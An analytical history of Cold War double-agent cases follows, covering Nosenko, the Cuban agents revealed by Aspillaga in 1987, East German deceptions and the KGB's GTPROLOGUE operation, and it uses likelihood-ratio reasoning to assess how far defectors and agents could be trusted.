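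Bagley did not believe that the KGB would ignore Oswald, a former US Marine who wanted to live in the Soviet Union. Oswald had told an American consul that he had offered to give the Soviets information about the Marine Corps and its radar. Bagley described a young Finnish couple who crossed the border in 1953 and asked for citizenship, whom the KGB questioned for 11 months and then sent to a camp. He also found it unbelievable that the only KGB officer with whom the CIA had secret relations happened to have dealt with Oswald three times.

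Bagley considered six explanations and rejected five: that KGB secrecy had kept Nosenko ignorant, that he had forgotten, that he was exaggerating, that he had made the story up, and that his story was true. The remaining explanation was that Nosenko had memorised a message from the Soviet leadership.

The House Select Committee on Assassinations agreed with part of this. In its published findings, *JFK Assassination Records*, it said it was certain that Nosenko had lied to somebody about Oswald. In 1964 he said that the KGB did not keep Oswald under surveillance, but in 1978 he said that it had opened Oswald's mail, wiretapped him and physically watched him. But the committee could not tell whether he lied on Moscow's orders or to make himself look important. It added that even if Moscow had sent him to reassure the Americans, the reassurance could have been true.

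Some of the committee's other evidence weakens Bagley's argument. The treatment of American defectors to the Soviet Union had varied widely. Some reported daily contact with Soviet intelligence, while others mentioned none. Oswald's widow testified that the KGB had never contacted him directly, though she assumed it had watched them both. But two other KGB defectors said that the KGB would have questioned him, and the committee thought it quite likely that Moscow was withholding a record of an interview.

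The coincidence is also smaller than Bagley suggested. Nosenko said that in 1959 he worked in a department dealing with American tourists, where a case like Oswald's might well have arrived. Bagley ruled out exaggeration partly because Nosenko had stuck to the story in detention and under oath, but Nosenko's asylum depended on being believed, which gave him a strong reason to stick to an exaggeration.

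### Golitsyn as the standard of comparison

In the litmus test, an officer compares a doubtful source with a trusted one. After his first meetings with Nosenko, Bagley cabled Washington that he had "conclusively proved his bona fides". He changed his mind when he returned to headquarters and read Golitsyn's reports. Nosenko's information overlapped with Golitsyn's on at least a dozen points, including a lead to a spy inside the CIA, and Nosenko's versions tended to contradict Golitsyn's leads or point elsewhere. Hart said that the CIA had turned against Nosenko because of Golitsyn's theories. Bagley insisted that the overlap had made him suspicious before any theory did.

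A disagreement between two sources shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. The CIA's officers decided it was Nosenko. But J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, concluded that Nosenko was genuine and Golitsyn was trying to mislead them.

Golitsyn had supplied valuable facts. Bagley says his information led to the final exposure of Kim Philby, the Soviet spy in British intelligence, and to the detection of other spies in Western European governments. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes Golitsyn's lead to a spy known as "Sasha", who had worked for the CIA in Germany. The CIA identified Sasha as Igor Orlov. Golitsyn, however, turned this one case into a theory that several Soviet spies held senior positions in the agency. He also claimed that the split between China and the Soviet Union was a KGB trick. A psychiatrist and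 a clinical psychologist separately diagnosed him as paranoid.

The CIA nevertheless gave Golitsyn the tapes and records of Nosenko's interviews, and let him suggest questions for the interrogators. James Angleton, who ran the agency's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, also asked him to assess other Soviet defectors and volunteers. Golitsyn cast doubt on all of them. One was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel whose reports were extremely valuable during the Cuban missile crisis, and whom the Soviets executed in 1963. Angleton had at first seemed to accept Penkovsky, but came to doubt him after Golitsyn reviewed the files, so Golitsyn's mistaken belief was used as evidence against people who had no connection to him.

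The officers also avoided examining the standard itself. A paper of about 900 pages on Nosenko included suggestions that Golitsyn had contradicted himself, and Angleton objected to sending the FBI a report that contained them. After long negotiations, his staff and the Soviet division agreed on a version half as long.

Even if Golitsyn was right on a disputed point, Nosenko might have been honestly mistaken. Agreeing with Golitsyn would not have cleared Nosenko either, because the KGB could work out roughly what Golitsyn knew and let a plant repeat it.

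### What Nosenko gave away

Cost accounting means asking whether the other side would have given up the source's information to make a deceiver believable. Hart offered two examples in Nosenko's favour. Nosenko had helped the Americans find a system of 52 microphones in their Moscow embassy, 42 of which still worked. He had also provided a lead to a Soviet spy in a sensitive post in a Western European government, whom a court later convicted. Hart knew of no case in which the Soviets had sacrificed so much.

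Bagley replied that the KGB had already lost both secrets. Six months before Nosenko, Golitsyn had named some of the offices that contained microphones. Golitsyn also knew of the European spy's reports, though not the spy's name. The KGB had broken off contact with the spy as soon as Golitsyn defected. In Bagley's view, Nosenko only helped the authorities catch the spy sooner.

If Bagley was right, the Americans would have found the microphones and the spy without Nosenko, so the KGB lost only the extra time it would have had to use them. Nobody knows how long that would have been, and the microphones might have kept picking up embassy conversations for weeks or for years. This evidence still favours Nosenko, though less strongly than Hart told the committee.

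Revealing a damaging secret is stronger evidence that a defector is genuine than failing to reveal one is that he is a plant. Suppose that 40% of genuine KGB defectors can reveal something extremely damaging, and that the KGB would let a plant do so only 2% of the time. Suppose also that the officer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the man is genuine.

| What he reveals | Genuine defector | Plant | Likelihood ratio | New odds that he is genuine |
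|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something extremely damaging | 40% | 2% | 20 | 80 to 1 |
| Nothing extremely damaging | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | about 2.4 to 1 |

A very damaging revelation can practically clear a source because deceivers avoid making one. The lack of one does not prove that he is lying, since many honest defectors had modest jobs or knew only secrets that someone else had already betrayed. The 2% is the weak figure in the table because it depends on guessing what the KGB would be willing to sacrifice. If the KGB would make such a sacrifice one time in five, the ratio for a damaging revelation would be only 2. Mid-level officers might guess too low if they did not know what a larger deception was worth to the other side.

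### What should have happened next

An officer using the predictive test works out, before he knows the outcome, what should happen if the source is a plant and what should happen if he is genuine. Bagley recalled that the officers thought the hostile interrogation might take between two weeks and two months. They questioned Nosenko on 292 days without getting a confession. The result counts slightly in his favour, but a disciplined plant might also have held out.

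A more useful prediction was that if the KGB had sent Nosenko to hide senior spies in the CIA, someone should eventually have found them. Robarge writes that apart from Sasha, there were no known Soviet penetrations of the agency in Angleton's time. The record would look the same if a spy had gone undiscovered, and Bagley continued to believe that some had existed. Still, the longer investigators searched without finding one, the less likely the theory became.

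This approach can provide evidence for or against deception, provided that officers do not revise the prediction when it fails. Its disadvantage is the delay. The CIA had to decide what to do with Nosenko in 1964, before it had the evidence that emerged over the next thirty years.

Heuer developed a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses from his work on the case. An analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and gives the most weight to evidence that fits some explanations much better than others. A former student of his deception course used the method to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing a fire had destroyed its chemical weapons plant at Rabta.

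### 1,277 days in isolation

Nosenko suffered most of the harm from the CIA's suspicion. The agency held him for 1,277 days and left him unquestioned for 985 of them, because his captors thought isolation would increase the pressure to confess. According to Hart, they copied the conditions in which the KGB had held an American professor in Moscow. Nosenko had to get up at six and could not lie down again until ten at night. The guards had orders not to talk to him or smile at him, and listened to their television through earphones so he would not hear it. At one point he appeared to hallucinate, and a medical officer decided he was pretending.

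Bagley said that nobody had touched or threatened Nosenko, that a doctor supervised his diet, and that the agency's leaders had approved the detention. He also said that they had not planned to hold Nosenko for long. They had feared that he would avoid their questions if they confronted him while he was free.

His interrogators used the polygraph to frighten him. Before the test in April 1964, they told the examiner to say that Nosenko had failed. They also attached a device that would supposedly read his brainwaves. In October 1966 he spent more than 28 hours on the machine over several days, and they left him strapped to the chair during breaks of up to four hours. *The Analysis of Yuri Nosenko's Polygraph Examination*, a report for the House committee, records that the examiner in 1966 thought Nosenko had lied in answer to two questions about Oswald. Richard Arther, the committee's consultant,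 considered the 1966 test the most valid, but CIA examiners who reviewed it called it invalid. Those conditions might well have made an innocent man appear to be lying.

Hart also read out a note, mostly in Bagley's handwriting, about fabricating a confession that would be useful in any "eventual disposal" of Nosenko. MuckRock reports that the CIA removed material from the version of Hart's study it gave Congress, including a list of possibilities, one of which was secretly executing Nosenko. Bagley denied any murderous intentions.

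The House committee concluded that the harsh treatment had also virtually ruined Nosenko as a source on the assassination. Whatever he said afterwards might reflect his memory, his isolation or what his interrogators had told him.

### Volunteers the CIA did not believe

According to Royden, Angleton came to regard almost all important defectors and volunteers from the Soviet Union as KGB plants. He never accepted Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer whose information exposed George Blake in British intelligence and Heinz Felfe in West German intelligence. At the 4 to 1 odds used in these examples, a service that rejected every volunteer would turn away four genuine sources for each plant it avoided. It would also struggle to notice its mistake, because the people it turned away would send no reports that might later prove true.

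Officers from the period told Royden and others that this attitude had paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. The size of the loss is uncertain. For lack of time, a CIA study of the affair did not examine the effect on other Soviet operations in depth, and the people consulted for it disagreed. One of the few systematic checks was a 1971 review by the CIA officer Burton Gerber, who concluded that many of the rejected volunteers had been genuine.

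Angleton also let Golitsyn search the personnel files of CIA staff for Soviet spies. The search damaged the careers of innocent officers, some of whom later received compensation. Clare Petty, who worked on Angleton's own staff, came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent.

Robarge judges Angleton's earlier years more favourably, when he usefully urged caution in an agency eager for Soviet sources. Soviet intelligence had penetrated several Western services, so it was sensible to suspect that the CIA might be next. But Angleton concentrated so heavily on the Soviets that he largely ignored other hostile services, including Cuba's.

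### The swing towards belief

The CIA forced Angleton out in December 1974, and what Robarge calls an "anti-Angleton orthodoxy" quickly took hold. Hart told the House committee that he saw no reason to think Nosenko had ever said anything untrue, except when he had forgotten, did not know or was exaggerating after drinking. But Hart also did not find Nosenko's testimony about Oswald credible, and said he would disregard it if he were in the committee's place.

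Hart admitted that he had difficulty distinguishing a defector's bona fides, meaning whether he is really a defector, from his credibility. Both sides seem to have had this difficulty. Bagley treated Nosenko's false statements as evidence that the KGB controlled him, while Hart treated the evidence that Nosenko was genuine as a reason to trust what he said. A genuine defector can lie to make himself more valuable, which is probably the best explanation of Nosenko's story about Oswald.

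The House committee called Nosenko an unreliable source on whether the KGB had contacted or watched Oswald, but it left open whether Moscow had sent him.

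## The Cuban double agents revealed in 1987

While the CIA doubted almost every volunteer from the Soviet Union, it trusted agents in Cuba who were secretly working for Fidel Castro's government. It learned how many there were when a Cuban intelligence officer defected in June 1987.

### A defector and a television series

On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, a 40-year-old major in Cuban intelligence, took a car from the Cuban embassy in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. In early 1988 the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he had told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been a double agent.

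Havana reacted within weeks, and on 6 July Cuban television began a series called "The CIA War Against Cuba". The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* describes film of American diplomats in woods outside Havana, picking up bags, marking benches and leaving electronic equipment, apparently unaware of the camera. Other programmes presented Cubans who said they had infiltrated the CIA. On 24 July ten of these agents held a press conference and displayed hollow rocks in which the CIA had supposedly left their money, and radios hidden in a briefcase, a picnic basket and two toolboxes. One said the CIA had given him a medal at the suggestion of its director, William Casey.

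The ten gave reporters three different reasons for going public. They said first that the CIA had already found them out, then that they wanted to expose its plots, and finally that their government had feared they were about to be exposed. Time magazine offered a simpler explanation that August, reporting that their cover was already gone because Aspillaga was talking to the CIA. If so, Havana lost very little by revealing them.

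### Four dozen, or 27

Several numbers appear in accounts of the affair, and they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agents at the press conference | Reporters who attended |
| 27 | Agents whose stories Cuba made public | The Cuban government |
| About 48 | CIA agents whom Cuba controlled | Brian Latell, mainly from defectors |
| 55 | Operations against the CIA in which Aspillaga took part | Aspillaga |
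| 151 | US staff in Havana whom Cuba accused of spying | The Cuban government |
| 350 | Cuban agents in other countries | Aspillaga |

Latell, a retired CIA analyst, was the US government's senior intelligence officer for Latin America. According to MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012), he interviewed Aspillaga over several days in 2007 and read his unpublished memoir. He also spoke to other defectors and to CIA officers, and went through thousands of pages of declassified documents. *Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of Latell's book in the CIA's in-house journal, puts the number of double agents at "more than four dozen".

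The figure of 27 comes from the Cuban side. *How the CIA burned its fingers* (Painter, 1992) reviews a book on the case by Ron Ridenour, which a Havana publisher released in 1991. Ridenour counted 26 Cubans and an Italian living in Cuba. One had worked inside the CIA's network for 21 years, and the others for an average of 15.

These two figures are compatible. Havana chose which agents to show, and it may have left out people who had died, retired or become an embarrassment. Latell's total presumably includes most or all of the 27.

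Neither figure shows what share of the CIA's Cuban agents were false, because neither comes with a total. If the agency had 50 agents in Cuba over those years, 48 would be 96% of them, but if it had 200, 48 would be 24%. The claim about "nearly every" agent therefore depends on what Aspillaga knew, and some later accounts drop the "nearly". The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says in its subheading that all the recruits in Cuba fooled the agency. It also counts the four dozen over 40 years, although Castro had been in power for only 28 when Aspillaga defected.

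### Recruits whom Havana had prepared

The United States had no diplomats in Havana from the early 1960s until 1977, so the CIA looked for Cubans who travelled. The ten at the press conference included a tuna boat captain, a merchant seaman, an airline cabin inspector and officials from the trade and sugar ministries. One said the CIA had recruited her in Spain in 1976, and others had met its officers in Panama, India and Japan.

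The Cuban government also knew who travelled. By Ridenour's account, it identified the people the CIA was most likely to approach and told them what to do if approached. All ten said they had been working for Cuban intelligence before they met anyone from the CIA.

This changes the odds before any testing begins. Suppose the CIA approaches 100 travelling Cubans. Twenty sincerely agree to spy for it, 40 agree because Havana has told them to accept any offer, and 40 refuse. The CIA now has 60 recruits, and the odds that any one of them is genuine are 1 to 2, far worse than the 4 to 1 used in earlier examples. An officer cannot tell from a recruit's acceptance alone whether the recruit is genuine.

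Once the CIA had officers in Havana, they worked in a city that Cuban security controlled. Leaving money in a hollow rock protects a genuine agent because nobody sees him with an American, but it also gives the case officer fewer chances to judge him in person. Cuban security knew where the rock was and could put a camera near it.

### True reports and passed polygraphs

Ridenour says that Cuba protected the agents by giving them information that was always accurate but often too late to be useful, as MI5 had done with Garbo. The claim that it was always accurate comes from the Cuban side, which was boasting about the operation. Anderson and Van Atta's sources in the CIA said that the agents had supplied fabricated information, which reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan. Both accounts may be partly right, because dozens of agents sent reports for years and Havana had to tell the truth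 only where the CIA could check.

The CIA also gave information away through its questions. The agents said their American contacts repeatedly asked about Castro's travel habits and health, which the agents took as evidence of a plan to kill him.

At least one Cuban double agent passed a polygraph. *Book Review*, on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, quotes the memoirs of Alan Trabue, a CIA examiner. Trabue tested a Cuban agent and found the results "clearly and unmistakably nondeceptive". About two years later, he heard that Castro had appeared on television with his arm around the man's shoulders. According to the site, this was probably Nicolás Sirgado, an Interior Ministry officer who reportedly passed three times. Another article on the site, *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* (2016), quotes Scott Carmichael, a retired US military counterintelligence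 investigator, who wrote that "agent after agent" had beaten the CIA's tests.

The site opposes polygraphs, but it is quoting a CIA examiner's account of his own mistake. Carmichael's phrase is harder to use because he doesn't say how many agents took the test or whether any failed. Sullivan (2017), a former examiner who defends the method in *CIA and the Polygraph*, says that polygraphs have uncovered numerous double agents. He mentions a Czech whom the CIA caught in 1979 even though his service had trained him to beat the machine.

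The polygraph is unreliable enough that one double agent passing would not be surprising, but a long run of passes would suggest a shared cause. If each double agent independently had a one in five chance of passing, ten would all pass only about once in ten million times. Training is one possible cause. Sullivan says that in 1979 only the Czechs trained their agents to beat the polygraph, but AntiPolygraph.org says that Ana Montes, a Cuban spy in the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), had such training in Cuba before she joined the agency in 1985.

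### "Bush-league amateurs"

The CIA also underestimated Cuban intelligence. SPYSCAPE's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* quotes Latell as saying that, until the summer of 1987, Americans viewed Cuban intelligence officers as "bush-league amateurs". Aspillaga said the Cubans had encouraged this impression. The Soviets had trained them, and double agents had been central to Cuba's defence from the start.

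An officer who thinks the other side could never run a double agent for 15 years will probably blame a late report on bad luck. He may also assume that money is enough to explain why an agent works for him. One defector told Latell that 95% of Cuban agents were unpaid, so most of them were working for a cause, and the CIA's payments did little to weaken their commitment to it.

The agency did have warnings. Mary Ferrell Foundation's *A Record from Mary's Database* summarises an American television report of July 1978 about Manuel Consuelo, whom a Cuban newspaper had just revealed as a double agent with eight years in the CIA. The agency confirmed that he had worked for it. The case showed that Cuba could run a double agent for eight years, though it did not by itself show that dozens of other agents were false.

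### Five agents who agree

Suppose five agents in Cuba all tell the CIA that Castro will not send more troops to Angola. Each would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the agents are independent, the ratios multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

An analyst who began at even odds would now be 99.9% sure.

If one office in Havana writes all five reports, the last four are certain to match the first whether it is true or false. Each of those four therefore has a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is 4, the same as for the first report alone. Even a ratio of 4 assumes that the office tells the truth as often as an honest agent would. If the office would send the same message whether or not it was true, the combined ratio is 1. If the office is more likely to send the message when the message is false,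 the ratio is below 1, and the five reports are evidence that the troops are going.

The analyst won't know which situation he is in. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that one office controls all five agents and a 90% chance that they are independent. If the claim is true, independent agents would all report it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and agents controlled by one office would all report it 80% of the time. The weighted average is about 37%. If the claim is false, independent agents would all report it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), but controlled agents would still do so 20% of the time, so the average is about 2%. Five matching reports are therefore about 18 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

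| Agents who all agree | Ratio if they are certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of common control | Chance of common control after they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18 | 25% |
| 10 | About 1 million | 9 | 51% |
| 20 | About 1 trillion | 4.5 | 91% |

Even a small doubt about whether agents are reporting independently removes most of the value of their agreement, and beyond a certain point more agreement makes the claim less certain. If twenty honest agents each had an independent 20% chance of getting something wrong, they would all be right only about once in 87 times. Complete agreement would be a reason to suspect that somebody was coordinating their reports.

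A skilled opponent avoids making its double agents agree too closely. MI5's Twenty Committee did this, and an office in Havana could also have let its agents differ on details. Since another controlled agent would add nothing, the analyst would do better to look for evidence that Havana could not have arranged, such as an intercepted message or an aerial photograph. One such item with a likelihood ratio of 4 would quadruple the odds.

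Comparing agents' reports can also discredit an honest agent. If five double agents say that no troops are leaving and a sixth, honest agent says he saw troops board a ship, the sixth looks like the fabricator. In Cuba, such comparisons could have helped protect the double agents from suspicion when other people contradicted them.

### How far Aspillaga can be trusted

The CIA learned of its mistake from Aspillaga, a defector who wanted asylum, and then from the Cuban government, which wanted to embarrass it. Aspillaga said that nearly all the CIA's agents in Cuba were double agents. Havana could have sent a false defector to make the same claim even if it were untrue, so that the CIA would drop any good agents it had there.

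A former senior American counterintelligence official raised this possibility in the Miami Herald in September 1987. He thought Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer, and compared him to Golitsyn, whose warnings had turned the CIA against genuine Soviet volunteers. A source close to the Cuban government told the newspaper that Aspillaga had been a low-level consular official who looked after Cuban students in Bratislava.

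The evidence about the 27 does not depend much on Aspillaga. The CIA knew who its agents were, and could recognise its own officers in the film and its own radios on the table. Havana could hardly have staged this without having discovered the operations.

It is less clear when each agent began working for Cuba. A genuine agent caught in 1980 might well agree to say he had been loyal to Cuba all along, especially if the alternative was prison. Anderson and Van Atta's sources said some had been loyal to Castro from the beginning and that Cuban intelligence had turned others later. An agent in the second group would have sent genuine reports at first, and the CIA would have been wrong to discard all of them.

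Most of the evidence for the wider claim is not public. CIA sources told the two columnists that Aspillaga had supplied enough names and dates to convince them. He also offered to identify 350 Cuban agents abroad, but Time reported that he would do so only after they had had time to get home safely. Exposing that many agents would normally do great harm to a plant's own side, but the delay would reduce that harm, so the offer is weaker evidence that he was genuine.

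Robert Gates, a former CIA director, later said that double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said that the failure had lasted more than 20 years. They had no reason to invent something so embarrassing, but they may have been relying on Aspillaga's debriefing. Their statements show that senior officials accepted his account, but are weaker evidence that he was right about every agent.

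Aspillaga's record on the double agents doesn't settle whether his other claims are true. He told Latell that his superiors ordered him to point his radio antennas at Texas hours before President Kennedy's assassination. Coffey notes that no other source supports this.

### The East German double agents

Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, argued in a journal article reported by the Washington Free Beacon that the agency had failed just as badly in East Germany. Much of his evidence came from former East German intelligence officers. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent who had worked there had either been a double agent from the start or become one. Two former officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, made a similar claim in 2009.

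As in Cuba, the opponent controlled the supply of recruits. Wolf's service identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent double agents for him to recruit.

Scholars have taken the claim seriously. The summary of a book on East German intelligence, with Macrakis listed as an author or editor, says that the ministry controlled all the CIA's East German sources. But Wolf could count only the agents his colleagues had caught or planted. Neither his memory nor the Stasi's files would include an undetected agent, so neither could establish that there were none. Aspillaga likewise could not have known about agents whom nobody had detected.

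Wolf also had a reputation to defend. University of Nebraska Press' *Excerpt* (2019), from a book on Cold War spy stories, says he wrote during bitter arguments about the East German past and chose his words to avoid more legal trouble. He had hoped to leave out certain agents and included them only because they had already been exposed.

Fischer sued the CIA in 1996, saying it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Some of his conclusions go further than this evidence. He wrote that everything the CIA knew about East Germany from 1961 to 1989 was what Wolf wanted it to know, which can hardly have been true of satellite photographs. He also believed that Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet electronics researcher whom the CIA regards as one of its most valuable agents, was a double agent. *Well that was fast…* (2016), a blog post that quotes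 the article, shows that Fischer presented this as his own belief.

### Agents who may have been genuine

Rolando Cubela, a hero of the Cuban revolution, plotted with the CIA in the 1960s to kill Castro. Coffey's review calls him a double agent, but AARC's obituary, *Rolando Cubela, Cuban revolutionary who became involved in a CIA plot*, reports only that some people suspected he was one. Cuban intelligence could have learned of the plot from somebody close to him without controlling him. A defector who later heard that Havana had known everything could easily have assumed that Cubela was working for Cuba.

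A clearer case is Rolando Sarraff Trujillo, a cryptographer in Cuban intelligence who became a CIA source. According to HeraldNet's *Cuban helped crack U.S. spy ring*, his information helped the FBI break up three major Cuban spy networks in the United States. Cuba would have been very unlikely to sacrifice three networks to make one double agent believable, so he was almost certainly genuine. His case shows that a Cuban with excellent access could be willing to help the CIA, though it does not show that any particular agent before 1987 was genuine.

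### What changed afterwards

According to MercoPress, the United States increased its counterintelligence work against Cuba after Aspillaga defected. Latell counts four arrests of Cuban spies between 1959 and 1995, and more than ten times as many between 1998 and 2011. The increase in arrests shows that investigators were taking Cuba more seriously, but not that the CIA had become better at testing its own agents.

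Mustian and Goodman report in *How accused US diplomat-turned-Cuban spy avoided scrutiny for decades* that intelligence from 1987 about an American known as Castro's "super mole" may have referred to Manuel Rocha, a diplomat arrested in 2023. Montes passed a DIA polygraph in 1994 and went on spying until 2001. The Defense Department's inspector general responded in 2005 by recommending more polygraph tests.

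Fischer says no serious inquiry followed the discovery of the double agents, and that the CIA defended itself by saying they had supplied some good intelligence. They probably had, but their reports added little if the CIA could not tell which were true until it had checked them against other sources.

The Los Angeles Times' *Double Agent Says He Infiltrated CIA* (1991) reports that Havana identified José Rafael Fernández Brenes as another double agent. He had spent more than three years in the United States, where the CIA had supposedly recruited him. He said he had kept Havana informed about Tele Martí, a US television station aimed at Cuba, which Cuban technicians jammed almost as soon as it began broadcasting in March 1990. If his account is true, he was deceiving the CIA nearly three years after Aspillaga's warning.

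The CIA was also accepting Soviet double agents in these years, including GTPROLOGUE, whom the KGB sent in 1987. Time's 1995 article *The CIA* reports that agency officials discovered the Soviet deception in 1991 but kept sending the double agents' information to the White House and the Pentagon without a warning.

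## True information used as bait: GTPROLOGUE and the Khost bomber

GTPROLOGUE was the CIA's codename for Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer in the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, which hunted foreign spies inside the Soviet Union. He volunteered to the CIA in Moscow in May 1987 and supplied information until July 1990, working for the KGB the whole time. *Beautiful in Another Context*, an article by former US government contractor Alexander Orleans in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, reconstructs the case mainly from memoirs and journalists' books because the agency's records are still secret. Those sources disagree even about when the case began.

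### The losses of 1985 and 1986

The KGB sent Zhomov to protect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose job was to check the agency's Soviet sources for signs of KGB control. On 13 June 1985 Ames gave the KGB several pounds of documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best sources on the Soviet Union. Over the following months the KGB arrested one after another, and several were later executed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the CIA lost more than 20 operations in this period. The agency knew that Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who fled to the Soviet Union in 1985, had betrayed some of them, but he could plausibly account for fewer than half.

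According to the CIA Inspector General, the agency considered three explanations: its officers or sources had been careless, the KGB had broken into the Moscow station or its communications, or someone inside the CIA was a spy. In 1986 a senior official reviewed the lost cases and found problems in each one that could explain its failure. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because he could probably have found problems in the surviving cases too.

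The KGB encouraged the CIA to believe either of the explanations that did not involve a spy. Between March and October 1986, a "Mister X" who claimed to be a KGB officer sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn, blaming one of the losses on a technical penetration of the Moscow station. The CIA later concluded that the KGB had invented him. Zhomov was assigned to support the other explanation, that brilliant KGB surveillance and poor American tradecraft had exposed the sources. Some officers at the Moscow station already feared that the KGB had surveillance teams they could neither see nor shake off.

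### The approach on the Red Arrow

Zhomov was 32, had served in the KGB for ten years and spoke almost perfect English. He supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, so he could plausibly know how the KGB had caught the CIA's sources.

Jack Downing, the head of the CIA's Moscow station, regularly took the Red Arrow, the overnight train to Leningrad. One night in May 1987 Zhomov approached him in the last carriage and passed him documents that included recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note. Zhomov described his job accurately in the note but did not give his name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he would spy for the CIA in the hope of moving to America.

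The note also told Downing how they would communicate. Every Friday night he was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave the car unlocked with his briefcase inside, and go in for a meal or a film. Zhomov would search the car, supposedly looking for diplomatic mail, and leave new documents in the briefcase. To reply, Downing could leave a marked envelope there for Zhomov to take. They could also exchange papers on the train. Downing went out every Friday, but Zhomov left something only about once a month, on unpredictable dates.

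A genuine officer in Zhomov's position might have designed the same plan, because it gave him an official reason to be in Downing's car. The plan also meant the CIA could never question him at length. A face-to-face meeting with a source in Moscow could safely last only about four to seven minutes. If Downing asked for a meeting, Zhomov could reply that his own teams would notice his absence, and his job gave him no excuse to travel abroad. The KGB had weeks to prepare each answer, so it had little to fear from the unexpected questions that can expose a liar in an interview.

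### A forecast that the KGB made true

In June 1987 Zhomov delivered documents about a coming KGB operation. His directorate planned to send the Moscow station a series of false volunteers, chosen to be so attractive that the CIA would have no time for genuine ones. The false volunteers began to appear in July and kept coming for another four months, as he had described.

The KGB decided whether Zhomov's prediction of a secret operation came true, so its success was not the excellent confirmation it appeared to be. Suppose a genuine source's forecast of this kind would be right only 80% of the time because plans change, while the KGB would almost always carry out an operation its own double agent had announced. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.8, which makes the correct prediction very slight evidence against him.

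In another delivery that June, he gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the sources it had lost in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each. He attributed all the losses to his directorate's skill and the Americans' mistakes. The KGB had already arrested everyone on the list, so, like Garbo's warnings of invasions, it was true but came too late to be useful.

The CIA knew the volunteers were false but accepted them because its officers feared that rejecting them all would lead the KGB to suspect a leak and find Zhomov. The KGB had told the CIA that the volunteers were meant to keep it busy, yet running them still took up most of the station's time and staff.

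A careless KGB mistake exposed two of the volunteers as false. The KGB apparently did nothing to repair the damage, though it probably would have if it had cared whether the CIA believed in them. The Moscow station seems to have blamed the mistake on the directorate's usual poor standards. Orleans points out that this explanation did not fit Zhomov's claim that the same directorate had, in recent years, become good enough to catch nearly all the CIA's sources.

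Zhomov's reporting also harmed at least one other person. Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic, volunteered to the CIA, and in 1989 the agency apparently discarded his information because it thought Zhomov's reports on false volunteers applied to him. Ames was one of the few officers who correctly believed that Fedorenko was genuine.

### The rule about staff officers

Some CIA leaders thought Zhomov's timing and position were suspiciously good. But much of the Soviet division had come to accept as a rule that the KGB never used its own career officers as dangles, and this counted in his favour.

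The rule came from Burton Gerber's 1971 study of the volunteers whom James Angleton's staff had condemned as plants. Gerber noticed that the KGB had not dangled a staff officer in any of the cases he examined. It had good reason not to, because a career officer who really changed sides could tell the CIA a great deal about how the KGB worked. FBI agents independently came to the same belief. As far as the public record shows, Gerber never suggested that the KGB would always behave this way.

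His observation was useful but limited. If one in ten of the KGB's dangles were staff officers, for example, there would still be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that a sample of 20 dangles included none. The study could also count only the dangles that the CIA had recognised. A staff officer who had fooled everyone would have been in the files as a genuine source.

A pattern like this also stops being evidence once the opponent knows that officers rely on it. Suppose that 30% of genuine volunteers from the KGB are staff officers, but only 1% of dangles are. Learning that a volunteer is a staff officer multiplies the odds that he is genuine by 30. If the KGB finds out, it has a reason to send staff officers when it most wants the CIA to believe them. Once 30% of dangles are staff officers, learning that a volunteer is one no longer changes the odds, and at 60% it halves them.

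Ames gave the KGB a good opportunity to learn how the CIA recognised double agents. When he first offered his services in April 1985, he described two or three Soviets who had volunteered to the CIA, and he later told the KGB that the agency had recognised them as double agents. The KGB could therefore study which of its dangles had failed. Ames eventually coached it on improving them, and Orleans thinks he probably mentioned the rule about staff officers, though no public document confirms this. The KGB also reduced the risk by keeping Zhomov in Moscow, where defecting would have been very hard.

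In the same years, CIA officers also relied on the assumption that if the KGB had a spy in the agency, it would not arrest everyone he named at once, because that would draw attention to him. But in 1985 and 1986, the KGB did almost exactly what they thought it would avoid. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Ames's handlers told him they regretted the arrests and believed their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

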